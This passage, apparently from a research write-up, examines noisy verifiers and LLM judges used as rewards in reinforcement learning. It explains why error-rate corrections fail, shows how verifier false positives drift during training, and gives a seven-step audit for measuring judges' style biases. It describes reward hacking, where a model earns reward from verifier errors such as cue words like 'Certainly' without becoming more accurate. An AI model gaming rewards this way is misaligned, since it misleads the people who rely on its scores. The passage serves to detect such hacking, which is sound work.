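Zhu and Kang gave this second version the true error rates, but it was still one of the five GRPO variants that did not help when half the answer keys were wrong. On database queries with real human errors, models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected data.

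The correction uses only the verdict and the average error rates. If a wrong answer key makes the verifier accept a wrong answer and reject the right one, the wrong answer still receives the higher reward after the correction. An answer that the verifier accepts only because it contains "Certainly" also keeps its higher reward.

Error rates can also change while the model learns. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers got stronger. If the false-negative rate stayed at 10% and a developer kept using the original correction, wrong answers would earn 0.88 on average and right answers 1, which would remove most of the incentive to be right. This drift appeared outside reinforcement learning, but the near-miss rule described earlier deteriorated even faster during training.

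Sending only rejected answers to a second verifier can reduce false negatives. In one study, this raised the final score by 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per training step by 6%. But it cannot remove false positives and may add new ones, and the study did not report how many it added. Other remedies have stricter requirements. Alternating with a correct verifier is possible only if one is available, and steering a judge's hidden states requires access to the model and a known cue.

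### A signed audit

Anyone who can run a judge a few thousand times can measure its directional shifts. The procedure below is for scores, with notes for verdicts.

1. **Collect texts from actual use.** Keep related texts together, such as several answers to one question, and count each group as a single independent case. Suppose the changes vary between texts with a standard deviation of 1 point, and repeated runs vary by 0.6. With two runs per version, about 270 independent texts are enough to detect a mean shift of 0.2 points four times out of five.

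2. **Make paired versions.** Include typos, informal spelling, paraphrases and new formatting at the rates at which they occur in practice, and at least one version that combines several of them. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) provides a usable prompt for polishing a text, which allows changes to word choice, sentence structure, formality and flow but not to facts, numbers or conclusions. For pairwise judges, make the edit to both answers in one test and to only one answer in another. Editing both shows whether the ranking is stable, and editing one shows which style the judge prefers.

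3. **Check the edits with people.** Ask them to compare a sample without telling them which version is the original. Their answers also show whether zero is the right target. In Soumik's study, two people preferred the Markdown version in 57% of 30 pairs, while four of the five judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs.

4. **Score the original and the altered version at least twice each.** Use the same model version and prompt, and mix the runs in random order. The repeat runs on the original serve as the control.

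5. **Report the signed mean shift with a confidence interval.** For verdicts, report the flips in each direction as well. Then split the results by topic, dialect, length, original score, and whether the answer was right. Use a separate run to sort texts by original score. With twenty subgroups, one will probably look significant by chance, so confirm any surprising result on new texts.

6. **Use a null hypothesis that fits the output.** For scores, reverse the sign of every change in a random selection of groups, recalculate the mean, and repeat this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these means that are at least as far from zero as the real one. For verdicts with three labels, also compare the flips with what random relabelling would produce.

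7. **Repeat the audit on the trained model's own outputs.** Do this before training, at several points during it and at the end, and look separately at the highest-scoring answers. For each question, check whether answers with more of a feature, such as length or lists, earn higher rewards than equally good answers with less of it. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates on the same outputs, which requires a trusted check on a sample of them. If the reward rises while accuracy on that sample does not, the model may have found an error that the first audit could not have detected.
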